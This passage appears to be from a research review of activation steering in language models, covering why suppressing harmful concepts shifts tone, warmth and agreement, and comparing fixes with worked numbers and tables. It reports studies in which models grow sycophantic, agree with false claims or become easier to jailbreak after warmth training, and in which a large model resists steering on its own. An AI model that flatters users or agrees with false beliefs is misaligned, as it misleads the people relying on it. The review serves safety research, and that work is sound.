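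### Larger models and harmful concepts

The experiments most relevant to harm suppression steered models against stereotypes or social bias. Most of Ong and colleagues' targets were matters of style or helpfulness, and many of the Claude features were opinions. Both studies tested suppression as well as amplification, so the choice of target limits their relevance more than the direction of steering does. Removing a harmful concept could have more or fewer side effects than making a model less thorough.

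The studies also don't establish how far their results apply to training. There is some reason to expect similar problems, since Siu and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety made models less safe, and training on human feedback increased political bias. But the numbers in the matrix and the table above come from steering, so they are not a sound basis for estimating the side effects of preference training.

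Evidence on the effect of model size is also limited, since three of the four studies used small or openly available models. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* compared Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and found that the larger one lost less of its general performance under steering. Some steering directions still cut the larger model's score on a general-knowledge test by 60%, while directions built from more examples typically cut it by around 8%.

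Steering may also have less effect of any kind on large models. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), the same type of steering changed fewer answers as model size increased. Both the side effects and the intended effect would then be smaller at a given strength. A developer would probably increase the strength to compensate, so it is more useful to compare side effects across model sizes at the same level of success on the target.

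Large models can sometimes resist steering while it is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to push models off topic. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, explicitly interrupted itself and returned to the question in 3.8% of cases, and smaller models did so less often. The researchers found 26 features connected with this recovery. Setting them to zero reduced repeated attempts at an answer by 25%. They warn that the same resistance could interfere with steering meant to make a model safer. These experiments measured lost performance and resistance to steering, so they do not show how much a large model's tone or opinions would drift when a developer suppresses a harmful concept.

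## Why suppressing one concept moves others, and which fixes help

Researchers have proposed at least five causes for these side effects, and several can operate in the same intervention. Each suggests a different fix, so a developer who misjudges the cause may choose a fix that cannot work.

### Correlated examples

A difference of means includes every average difference between the two sets of examples, even unintended ones. Harmful texts, for instance, are probably gloomier than harmless ones. Suppose each activation has two axes, harm and valence (how positive or negative the text feels). Harmful texts average (1, −0.6) and harmless ones (0, 0.2). The difference is (1, −0.8), and dividing by its length of 1.28 gives the unit direction (0.78, −0.62). The engineer may call this direction "harm", but it also has a large negative valence component.

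A sad but harmless text, such as a condolence letter, might have the activation (0, −0.5). Its component along the direction is −0.5 × −0.62 = 0.31. Projection subtracts 0.31 × (0.78, −0.62) = (0.24, −0.19) and leaves (−0.24, −0.31). The valence rises from −0.5 to −0.31, which makes the letter less sad. The whole change is off-target because the letter contained no harm.

The same flawed direction can affect tone differently depending on the formula. Full projection multiplies the valence of any harm-free text by about 0.61, which makes sad text less sad and cheerful text less cheerful. The milder, positive-only projection of Wu and colleagues would still make the condolence letter less sad but would not change cheerful text, so the average valence would rise. Plain subtraction would raise the valence of every text by 0.62α.

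Image models show the same problem. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026), a direction meant to change people's age also changed their gender when the example prompts mostly paired young women with old men.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a less visible case. Models had to decide whether one sentence contradicted another or followed from it (entailment). When they got a contradiction wrong, they nearly always answered "entailment". Comparing right answers with wrong ones therefore also compared the two labels, so the resulting direction could push a model towards one label regardless of the sentences' meaning. Extracting the direction with principal component analysis instead did not help, and accuracy on the true entailments still fell to 44.2%.

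The obvious fix is to balance the examples. If the harmless texts above were as sad as the harmful ones, with an average of (0, −0.6), the direction would be (1, 0) and projection would leave the condolence letter unchanged. Engineers can also project the unwanted attribute out of the direction or add examples in which it is reversed, but all three fixes require someone to notice the attribute first.

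Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, looked for such attributes automatically. They recorded activations from very unsafe and safe exchanges in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and matched each unsafe activation with the most similar safe one. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with only 16 entries on the differences. The components of the "unsafe" direction included cyberattacks and explosives, but also social media and, in both models, claims that a request is illegal. Subtracting the whole direction might therefore make the model less likely to warn users that something is illegal.

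To test how close each direction came to representing a single concept, Hiramatsu and colleagues added it while the model answered 128 ordinary instructions. A judge model named the concept that steering had introduced into each answer, and the researchers measured how similar these concepts were. In three of four settings, the average similarity was 0.16 to 0.24 for the whole unsafe direction and 0.29 to 0.55 for the components. In the fourth, the whole direction scored higher, 0.50 against 0.44, because it mostly represented cyberattacks.

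Part of the improvement came from using judge models to select the components. The test also measured consistency rather than specificity, so a component that always introduced both cyberattacks and a gloomy tone could score well.

### Shared representation

Better examples may not be enough if the model stores two concepts in overlapping directions. A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and language models seem to represent many more concepts than that, which researchers call superposition. If two concepts have unit directions with inner product c, subtracting α times the first direction from an activation changes its component along the second by −αc.

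*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three independent concepts that have to fit into two dimensions. If the three directions are evenly spaced, each pair has an inner product of −0.5. Removing one unit of any concept then adds half a unit of each of the other two.

Superposition is still a hypothesized cause of the side effects seen in practice. If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, but the overlap could be tiny. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common size for a model with 8 billion parameters, typically have an inner product of about 0.016 in magnitude. Removing one unit of the first would then change the second by less than 2% of a unit, so large side effects require more overlap than random directions typically have.

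Related concepts may well overlap that much. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model towards one concept also shifted others, and the size of the shift correlated with the distance between the concepts in a map of the model's representations. The correlation was 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for story themes, so distance accounted for about 42% and 18% of the variation. Each domain had only six hand-picked concepts. Some of these shifts may also follow from what the concepts mean, since a story that becomes more joyful will usually become less sad.

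In earlier work cited by *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steering towards positive sentiment made models refuse fewer harmful requests. The directions for sentiment and refusal could overlap, but correlated examples could also explain the result, since cheerful texts rarely contain refusals. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that a direction estimated from limited data can pick up other factors that occur alongside the concept. An experiment with a single estimated direction cannot separate the two causes.

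Overlap also does not fully explain these side effects. According to *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026), interference depends on which concepts are active together and how strongly, as well as on the angle between them. An inner product is symmetric, so overlap alone cannot explain why Ong and colleagues found pairs of behaviours whose effects on each other had opposite signs in the two directions.

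One possible fix is to train a model with separate concepts from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. They labelled its training text using a library of over 33,000 concepts and gave each concept its own learned direction. Just before choosing a token, the model rebuilds its activation as a sum of these directions, a set of unlabelled concepts and a remainder. Engineers can therefore work with a direction the model already uses instead of estimating one. Steerling's benchmark scores were within about 10% of the average for similar open models, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

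Suppressing one labelled concept, such as violence, could still change another, such as sadness, even though Madsen and colleagues write that this design avoids superposition. Separate directions need not be perpendicular, and 33,000 of them cannot all be perpendicular in a model of this size, which would normally have a few thousand dimensions. The training penalised statistical dependence between the labelled concepts as a group and the unlabelled ones, but not between two labelled concepts.

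### Promotion of opposite tokens

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of the final activation and that token's vector. Subtracting a concept's direction from the activation therefore lowers the scores of tokens whose vectors point the same way and raises those of tokens whose vectors point the opposite way.

Suppose three tokens start with equal scores, so each has a probability of 33%, and the concept contributes +2, 0 and −1.5 to them. Subtracting these contributions changes the scores by −2, 0 and +1.5. The model converts scores to probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

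probability of the third token = e^1.5 / (e^−2 + e^0 + e^1.5) = 4.48 / 5.62 = 80%

Gating avoids this by subtracting only positive contributions:

new score = old score − s × max(0, contribution)

where s sets the strength. With s = 1, the changes are −2, 0 and 0.

| Concept's contribution | Original probability | Plain subtraction | Gated subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 33% | 2% | 6% |
| 0 | 33% | 18% | 47% |
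| −1.5 | 33% | 80% | 47% |

Removing the first token completely would leave the other two at 50% each, so most of their rise under gating is a necessary result of suppressing the first. The third token's further rise to 80% under plain subtraction is off-target. If the target were insults, the opposite tokens might include compliments, and the model would become more flattering. Gating suppresses the unwanted token slightly less than plain subtraction does, leaving it at 6% instead of 2%.

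Steerling uses such a gate. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing" without the gate, the scores of unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose. With the gate, publishing terms still became less likely, and the scores of the opposed tokens did not change. This example covers only individual token scores, so it does not show that gating preserves the tone of whole replies. Steerling also suppresses a concept by subtracting its direction inside the network, and the gate does not cover that step.

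The positive-only projection of Wu and colleagues looks similar but does not solve this problem. It intervenes only when the activation contains the concept, but the intervention still raises the scores of opposed tokens.

### Changes in later layers

Most steering alters activations partway through a model, and the remaining layers process the altered activations. Attention layers use activations to determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. A change meant to remove a concept can therefore alter which parts of the prompt the model uses. The effect can also build up over a long reply, because each new token draws on tokens that the intervention has already altered.

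Some of the effect does not depend on these later calculations. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compared how well different concepts could be steered. In the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a small neural network could recover several factual concepts from the activations, but the concepts did not line up with the model's output, and steering them had no effect. Across three small models, alignment correlated with steering efficiency at 0.63 to 0.65. This suggests that much of the intended effect reaches the output fairly directly. An engineer may compensate for a poorly aligned direction by increasing α, which would disturb the later layers more.

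The choice of layer also matters. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) steered Llama 3.1 with sparse autoencoder features and found that the results were sensitive to the layer, the steering strength and the context. They also had difficulty telling apart features with similar themes. The sensitivity is consistent with an effect of later processing, but it could also come from features that represent their concepts poorly.

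Steering usually alters every token of the prompt and the reply. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained directions that alter only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, and found that this disrupted attention patterns less. On an arithmetic test, these directions cut accuracy by 18 to 29 percentage points, compared with 68 to 90 for directions applied to every token. The experiments used models with 2, 9 and 32 billion parameters and aimed to add concepts, not suppress them.

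### Instructions that name the unwanted concept

An instruction not to mention something usually has to mention it. People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one, which psychologists call the "white bear" effect. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for something similar in three open models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. They used 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and self-harm, and 136 prompts. Each prompt had five versions, which left the concept out, asked for it, banned it by name, banned a description of it, or banned something unrelated.

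The banned words appeared in 48.3% of outputs when the prompt asked for the concept, in 10.0% when it left the concept out, and in none when it banned the concept. The zero may partly reflect the method, since the study excluded outputs containing banned words from its analyses of suppression. The remaining outputs were still slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than outputs from prompts that left it out (similarity difference 0.012, 95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021).

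The effect was small, with a standardised effect size of 0.23. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 59% of comparisons would move towards the banned concept and 41% away from it. Some changes were still easy to recognise. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care.

The researchers also trained classifiers to detect each concept in the models' activations. The concept was easiest to detect when the prompt asked for it, harder when the prompt banned it, and hardest when the prompt left it out. The models therefore did not show the full white bear effect, in which a ban would make the concept more active than a request would. Some of the classifiers read activations from the whole prompt, including the words of the ban, so we would expect them to detect the concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati describe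 the evidence as correlational. The traces of the banned concept may help the model obey the ban, cause the shift in meaning, or do neither.

Banning a description of the concept instead of its name did not help, as it produced the same 0.012 shift. Describing only the wanted output, such as "write a calm summary", may be more promising, but none of the five versions did this. Training or steering can also suppress a concept without naming it in the prompt.

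### Comparing the fixes

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, compared several ways of reducing toxicity by both their target effect and their side effects. Their own method adjusts the strength of steering for each token:

h′ = (1 − g)h + g × steered h

where g is a number between 0 and 1 from a classifier that estimates how toxic the activation looks. They trained the classifier on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. For each method, they then chose the setting that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering general knowledge by at most 3%. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters.

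| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.4% | 10.66 | 74.2% |
| Difference of means, fixed strength | 14.2% | 11.12 | 73.1% |
| Difference of means, variable strength | 9.8% | 11.02 | 73.0% |
| On-off steering, depending on the prompt | 11.1% | 11.12 | 74.3% |

Variable-strength steering removed more toxicity for about the same loss of capability. It also beat on-off steering in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, where it cut toxicity from 18.5% to 3.5%, while on-off steering cut it only to 14.1%.

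The gate helps protect text unrelated to the suppressed concept. In one example, the researchers steered a model away from bananas and asked it to continue a story about an old man in a forest. Difference-of-means steering at fixed strength turned the story into a passage about computer code, whereas at variable strength the model wrote about an old man with many children.

These measurements cover capability and fluency, so they do not show whether the model's tone changed. Correlated examples can also skew the classifier. If toxic training sentences are sadder than harmless ones, g may be high for a condolence letter, and steering will still make the letter more cheerful. The harmless set should therefore include sad texts. Even then, an intervention can switch on when it should not, as conditional steering did in the bias tests of Siu and colleagues.

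Nonlinear erasure aims for a stronger guarantee. Removing a direction only defeats classifiers that look for the concept along straight lines, and a more flexible one may still find it. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to compress an activation into a code and another to rebuild the activation from the code and the concept's label. The training minimises

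reconstruction error + λ × dependence between the code and the concept

The label supplies the concept, so the code only needs to carry everything else. Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is fully independent of the concept, the code keeps all the other information in the activation.

The proof assumes that the concept is statistically independent of everything worth keeping. Harm and sadness violate this assumption if sad texts are more often harmful, because a text's sadness is then evidence about whether it is harmful. In that case, no method could erase all information about harm and keep all information about sadness. In simulations, though, small violations caused only small losses, and a developer who wants a model to stop writing harmful text doesn't need to erase every clue about harm. The method gave a better trade-off than earlier ones when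 predicting people's professions without using their gender. But the tests examined stored representations instead of generated text, so they don't show how the method would affect a chatbot's tone.

Instead of using the difference of means, an engineer can train a vector for its effect on the output. Wu and colleagues train each vector to make a response containing the concept more likely when the vector is added, and the ordinary response more likely when it is removed. For suppression, this method matched a simpler training objective on Gemma 2 and beat it on the larger Gemma 3 models.

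Bao and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between trained vectors and prompting. They added concepts to answers on an arithmetic test and recorded accuracy and a steering score from 0 to 2, which combines the concept's presence with relevance and fluency.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B: accuracy | Gemma 2 2B: steering score | Qwen 2.5 32B: accuracy | Qwen 2.5 32B: steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
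| No steering | 79.0% | – | 97.0% | – |
| Prompting | 61.0% | 1.03 | 93.4% | 1.47 |
| Vector on every token | 10.7% | 0.66 | 6.6% | 0.75 |
| Vector on four tokens | 50.5% | 0.36 | 78.2% | 1.04 |

Limiting the vector to four tokens preserved much more accuracy in the smaller model but weakened the steering. In the larger model, it improved both. Prompting was best on both measures in both models, though it reduced accuracy by 18 points in the smaller one. On a separate benchmark of ordinary instructions, the best four-token vectors slightly outscored prompting in these two models. Vectors also remained more effective than prompting when users asked the model to leave the concept out.

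On this evidence, prompting is the best method when users are cooperative, and varying the steering strength is the best-supported improvement to steering against toxicity. Bao and colleagues' figures may overstate the harm from suppression, because leaving a concept out of an arithmetic answer is usually easier than including one.

### Are side effects inevitable?

Gao and colleagues argue that unpredictable steering comes from the geometry of the model's representations, not from imperfect vectors. In their account, the difference between two activations is a sum of contributions from many overlapping concepts. A steering vector estimated from many texts never exactly matches the change a particular text needs. The size of the mismatch is predictable, but whether it helps or hinders the target concept depends on the mix of concepts in that text, and an engineer cannot work out that mix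 from the difference alone. They found the predicted structure across 100 concepts and several models. Their account mainly explains why the target responds differently from one text to another, and does not establish how much unrelated attributes must change.

Hiramatsu and colleagues attribute the side effects more to crude directions, since they could split an ordinary steering vector into more consistent parts. Wu and colleagues similarly attribute much of the gap between steering and prompting to weak training objectives. Two other results support this explanation. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found several distinct directions that controlled refusal about equally well in a small Qwen model, so a developer could choose the one with the fewest side effects. In *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), researchers changed only the units most selective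 for a psychological concept. Classifiers applied to the activations detected the intended change with little spillover to other concepts, but low spillover in the activations does not guarantee low spillover in the text.

Both sides could be right about different pairs of concepts. Correlated examples can cause side effects that better data would remove, and some overlap is mathematically unavoidable. It is still unclear how large a side effect remains with the best possible direction.

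An experiment could test whether the side effects come mainly from crude directions or from shared representation. Researchers would build a series of directions from increasingly well-balanced examples and adjust the strength of each so that all removed the same share of the target. They would then measure many other attributes on prompts that never produced the target. As the examples improve, the side effects should keep shrinking towards zero if crude directions are the main cause, but level off if shared representation is. In the second case, no direction that removes the same share of the target could reduce the side effects below a certain minimum. That minimum should be higher for concepts that overlap more, and lower in models with more dimensions trained on the same data.

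*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related test outside language models, using clinical recordings. Researchers set a growing share of dictionary features to their typical values in normal recordings. At each step, fixed classifiers scored the target concept and the off-target ones. The researchers added up the gap between the two scores across steps and subtracted the gap expected from changing features at random. The result separates concepts that can be steered selectively from those that the model represents but that can't be changed without affecting others. A similar test on language models would show which harmful concepts belong to each group.

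## Shifts in sentiment, tone and agreement

A model that stops insulting people will look more positive because insults are negative, as calculated earlier. Few researchers have directly measured whether suppressing harmful content also makes a model flatter its users, accept their false claims or avoid giving an opinion. Most of the relevant experiments changed warmth, emotion or agreement instead of suppressing harm, and some pushed in the opposite direction.

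### Five attributes that are easy to confuse

A "more positive" model could have changed in several ways. Suppose a student tells a chatbot that an essay is ready to hand in, but the essay does not answer the question.

| Attribute | What it measures | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | How positive or negative the wording is | "The essay is weak and misses the question." (negative) |
| Warmth | How friendly and well-meaning the model seems | "I can see how much work you put in, but it doesn't answer the question yet." |
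| Praise | How favourably the model judges the user or their work | "This is an excellent essay." |
| Agreement | Whether the model accepts the user's claim | "Yes, it is ready." |
| Evasiveness | Whether the model avoids answering | "Only you can decide when an essay is ready." |

The warm reply disagrees with the student, and "Yes, it is ready" agrees without warmth. The evasive reply contains nothing negative, so a sentiment classifier would probably miss the problem. Praise and agreement are sycophantic only if the essay does not deserve them, and a classifier can't detect this from the reply alone.

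Researchers often combine several of these attributes in one score. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a judge model rates sycophancy from 0 to 100 using a rubric that covers agreeing with wrong claims, flattering mediocre work, validating bad plans, mirroring opinions and giving in to pressure. A model that started flattering users more and giving in to pressure less could keep the same score.

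### Misplaced positivity

Sycophantic positivity is a cheerful or approving tone that the content of the exchange does not justify. Almajed and ALdayel (2026), in *Incongruent Positivity*, divide misplaced positivity towards people in distress into three categories:

- **Dismissive:** the reply brushes the concern aside, for example by telling an overwhelmed student to stop overthinking and move on.
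- **Minimising:** the reply plays the concern down with generic advice, for example by telling someone with burnout that everybody goes through it and that a daily walk helps.
- **Unrealistic:** the reply promises too much, for example by assuring someone who has failed a test three times that self-belief will fix everything.

All three fit the definition of sycophantic positivity, but they differ in how much they agree with the user. A dismissive reply contradicts the user about how serious the problem is, so a test of agreement would not count it as sycophantic. Unrealistic encouragement is closer to flattery because it is what people want to hear. The categories do not cover unearned praise or cheerful agreement with a false claim, which need separate scores.

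Almajed and ALdayel collected 745 Reddit posts and compared a human reply to each post with a reply from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. On posts about grief and stress, 15.4% of the model's replies were dismissive and 33.0% were minimising, compared with 7.0% and 26.8% of the human replies. On milder posts about relationships and general advice, the model's replies were minimising much less often than the human replies (19.4% against 56.8%). The paper's text and chart give different rates for unrealistic replies.

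The difference on the serious posts is also uncertain because annotators often disagreed about them. Their agreement was 0.31 for the serious posts and 0.88 for the mild ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If trained annotators struggle to recognise misplaced positivity towards grieving people, a judge model's scores for it may be unreliable too.

The researchers then fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on supportive replies that expressed either strong emotion or almost none. After training on strong emotion, the larger model minimised the user's concern in 62.1% of its replies to mild posts. After training on weak emotion, 58.4% of its replies to these posts contained no misplaced positivity. A fairly inaccurate classifier assigned these labels, so the percentages are rough. The results still suggest that teaching a model to express more emotion can make it worse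 at acknowledging a problem.

### What detoxification studies measured

The most direct evidence would come from studies that suppressed toxicity or hostility and then scored sentiment, praise and evasiveness, but researchers usually score toxicity and fluency instead. In *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) identified the words in a prompt most likely to trigger toxic text from GPT-2 and replaced them with blanks. Toxicity fell from 0.49 to 0.20, and fluency hardly changed. They used a sentiment classifier only in a separate sentiment experiment with different prompts, so the detoxified text may have become more cheerful without affecting any score they reported for it.

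The gap persists in newer work on larger models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers instructed models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, to insult the people a user mentioned, then used steering to undo the effect. A judge model scored the replies only for non-toxicity and coherence, so a reply that praised those people excessively could have received top scores on both.

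Other measurements suggest a change of tone but don't show what kind. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) found that GPT-2 XL wrote shorter passages with a more moderate vocabulary after being retrained on a detoxified version of its training text. The shorter passages may be more evasive or just more concise.

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) give examples of changes in tone in *CircuitSteer* but do not measure them. They suppressed toxicity, anger and sycophancy in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and scored each target along with fluency and general capability. They acknowledge that such scores do not fully show whether a model "has become safer, more evasive, or simply less coherent", so they also print some of the outputs.

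In one of these examples, the original Llama continued a sentence about a commentator named Beck with abuse of his political opponents and of Muslims. After ordinary difference-of-means steering, it described Beck's arguments as compelling. In another, a profane and self-mocking passage about photography became an account of being "elated" to start a job. But a passage attacking a woman named Nyberg remained hostile after steering, and the model now told her to report herself to HR and check her biases. Saadatinia and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, some for their large drops in toxicity, so the examples cannot show how often steered text becomes more positive.

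The choice of contrasting examples may have added some positivity. To build a direction for anger, the researchers compared angry texts with joyful ones. With a difference of means, subtracting this direction gives

h′ = h − α × (average angry activation − average joyful activation)

which removes anger and adds joy. Neutral texts would be a better contrast for a developer who only wants less anger. The paper's own method is less exposed to this problem because it keeps only features that are more common in angry texts, but the researchers measured only the probability of anger and not that of joy. They also tested a prompt that asked for a polite and professional tone. Greater politeness would be an intended effect of that prompt, so a study that uses one to remove toxicity cannot count the change as a side effect.

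Siu and colleagues came closer to measuring sycophancy after suppression. When they steered against social bias, they found a 3.7-point shift, but that figure combines sycophancy with three other social behaviours.

### Sentiment in rewritten posts

Researchers have measured sentiment before and after detoxification in a simpler task, rewriting existing posts. For *AraDetox* (2026), GPT and Gemini models rewrote harmful Arabic posts. Three sentiment classifiers rated 72% to 75% of the originals as negative, and a smaller share of the rewrites. Part of this drop necessarily follows from removing insults and profanity, which are themselves negative.

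Rewrites in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, became much less negative, while those in Gulf, Levantine and Egyptian dialects stayed closer to the original sentiment. If the dialect versions were equally free of abuse, the extra softening in the formal versions was unnecessary. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the classifiers handle formal Arabic and dialect.

Toxicity scores can encourage this softening, because a developer who chooses the method with the lowest score may end up with the blandest text. In *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025), models had to remove toxicity from Chinese posts while keeping their emotional polarity, so that an angry complaint stayed angry. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 removed toxic words well and kept the intense tone, but a toxicity classifier more often flagged their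 rewrites as still toxic.

In these tasks, the model rewrote other people's text. A chatbot with hostility suppressed has to write its own replies, including to people who are wrong, and the rewriting results do not cover praise or agreement.

### Training models to be warm

The best evidence that tone can affect accuracy comes from an intervention that raised warmth. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on 1,617 real conversations in which GPT-4o had rewritten the chatbot's replies in a warmer style with the same content.

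The warm models' error rate on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. These questions did not include any opinion from the user, so the increase is not evidence of sycophancy. When the researchers tested for sycophancy by adding a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap between the warm and original models widened to 11 points. In a further comparison, the gap was 12.1 points for questions that contained both a false belief and an emotional remark, and 6.8 points for questions that contained neither. About five points of the larger gap depended on the beliefs and feelings users had revealed.

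Ibrahim and colleagues checked other explanations for the warm models' errors. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in error rate from 7.4 to 7.0 points. They also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning by itself does not explain the mistakes. Asking for warmth in the prompt had effects similar to warm fine-tuning, but smaller and less consistent.

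Standard tests would have missed most of this. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the original models.

Warmth alone may not explain the effect, because the researchers' method for producing it included "validating language" as well as empathy and informal wording. A model trained to validate people's feelings could learn to validate their beliefs too, even though GPT-4o had instructions to keep the facts unchanged. This would be another case of correlated examples. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on warm replies that express disagreement, such as those of skilled therapists.

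Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training made models easier to jailbreak, whereas the refusal rates above did not change. Both results can be right, since a model may refuse a plainly harmful request and still comply with a manipulative one. To address this, they rewrote the users' side of the training conversations to be disagreeable and paired it with warm, calming replies, so that the model trains on examples of warmth without going along with the user.

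These experiments raised warmth directly, so their results would apply to a model with suppressed hostility only if the suppression had also made the model warm. A reply without hostility can still be as cold and concise as those in the control experiment.

### Steering emotion and address

In an April 2026 study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic researchers found directions in the model's activations for emotions such as happiness, love, calm and desperation. They used these directions to steer the model instead of training it. Adding the positive ones made the model more sycophantic, while suppressing them made it less sycophantic but harsher. The harshness is an off-target effect, because a model can stop flattering people and remain polite.

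This result makes a link between hostility and sycophancy plausible, but it does not show that suppressing harshness would make Claude more sycophantic. Ong and colleagues found that when two behaviours affect each other, the two effects have opposite signs in about a fifth of cases. Removing harshness also differs from adding happiness, since a neutral reply contains neither.

Another experiment, in *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), gives a reason to expect the opposite. Researchers steered "addressivity", the degree to which a model directs its words at a particular listener. Strengthening it made chat models more sycophantic, and weakening it made them less so. Steering random features at the same strength had no such effect. The results were much less consistent in pretrained models.

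Insults often address the listener directly, so a direction built from insulting and polite texts might also encode direct address. Subtracting that direction could make the model more impersonal and less sycophantic. Whether this outweighs any increase in warmth would depend on the examples and the model.

### Testing agreement from both sides

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, suppressed sycophancy in Llama 3 8B and checked whether the model also became less likely to agree with true statements. He wrote a pair of opposing statements on each of 25 topics. Some topics were matters of taste, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets, some were common misconceptions, and six were well-established facts, such as the shape of the Earth. The prompt told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation, presented one statement as the user's opinion and asked whether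 the model agreed. He ran each of the 50 items 20 times.

Testing whether the model agrees with both sides of a topic helps distinguish sycophancy from a consistent preference. The unsteered model agreed that cats are better 100% of the time and that dogs are better 95% of the time, so it was going along with whatever the user preferred. It agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films but only 16% of the time with the reverse, which suggests a preference for books rather than sycophancy. Buchan classed a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time, and seven topics met this threshold.

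He then built a direction from a separate set of training items,

v = average activation before disagreeing − average activation before agreeing

and added 2v at layer 8 while the model generated its answers. This was the highest strength he tested at which the text stayed coherent.

| Statements | Average agreement before steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides of the seven sycophantic topics | 93% | 89% |
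| Five true statements with high initial agreement | 96% | 14% |
| All six true statements | 89% | 20% |

The paper gives both 14% and 20% as the reduction for true statements. The initial average of 96% fits only without the statement that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, which the model initially accepted just 55% of the time. Apparently the 20% includes this statement and the 14% leaves it out. The 14% is the fairer comparison with the 89% for sycophantic topics because agreement started at nearly the same level, but the 20% better describes the overall loss on true statements. The difference between the two figures also implies that agreement with the dinosaur statement fell by roughly half or more, so the facts a model accepts least firmly may be the most vulnerable.

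Testers looking for sycophancy usually present only the false statement, such as "the Earth is flat", and would miss this loss. Llama never agreed with that statement before steering, so its agreement could not fall further, and the intervention would seem not to affect its responses to factual claims. The loss appears only when the user says that the Earth is round.

The direction was still partly selective. If it had pushed every answer equally towards "no", agreement with the true statements would have fallen about as much as sycophantic agreement did. The difference between the two reductions was 75 percentage points, compared with 7 points for a random direction on a subset of the items. Buchan could also predict how strongly a topic would respond from

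consistency = the lower of the two agreement rates

which is 95% for pets and 16% for books and films. This score correlated at 0.88 with the effect of steering on the original topics and at 0.84 on 12 new ones.

The side effect was larger when there was little sycophancy to remove. When Buchan dropped the instruction to act as a friend, sycophantic agreement fell to 5% without any steering. Steering at half the previous strength then cut agreement with three true statements from 100% to 70%. With the friendly prompt, the same steering cut it only to 97%. A developer who tested the direction only with the friendly prompt would have underestimated the side effect without that prompt, although each percentage comes from only about 30 answers.

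This side effect may come from the steering direction rather than from the model. Sycophantic and factual agreement occupied largely different regions of Llama's activations, but the steering direction overlapped with both about equally. A more selective intervention, perhaps on individual attention heads, might therefore affect sycophantic agreement without affecting factual agreement. Buchan's results on side effects come from one method and one model, Llama. He also tried Mistral 7B, but steering reduced its sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test.

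Another possibility is that steering partly suppressed the word "yes", since the questions were yes-or-no. *Don't Blame The Preferences* checked for a similar problem by reversing the order of the answer options, and by steering only the prompt or only the answer. Suppressing "yes" could explain some of the drop in agreement with facts, but not why sycophantic answers changed so much more.

### Other ways of suppressing sycophancy

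Some directions may reduce sycophancy with less damage. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models towards critical roles such as a sceptic or a judge. The best roles reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built direction in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model. The sceptic, the judge and the purpose-built direction all introduced no errors on 16 factual questions. However, the true error rate could still be as high as 17% at 95% confidence, so the test was too small to rule out a loss like the 14% that Buchan found.

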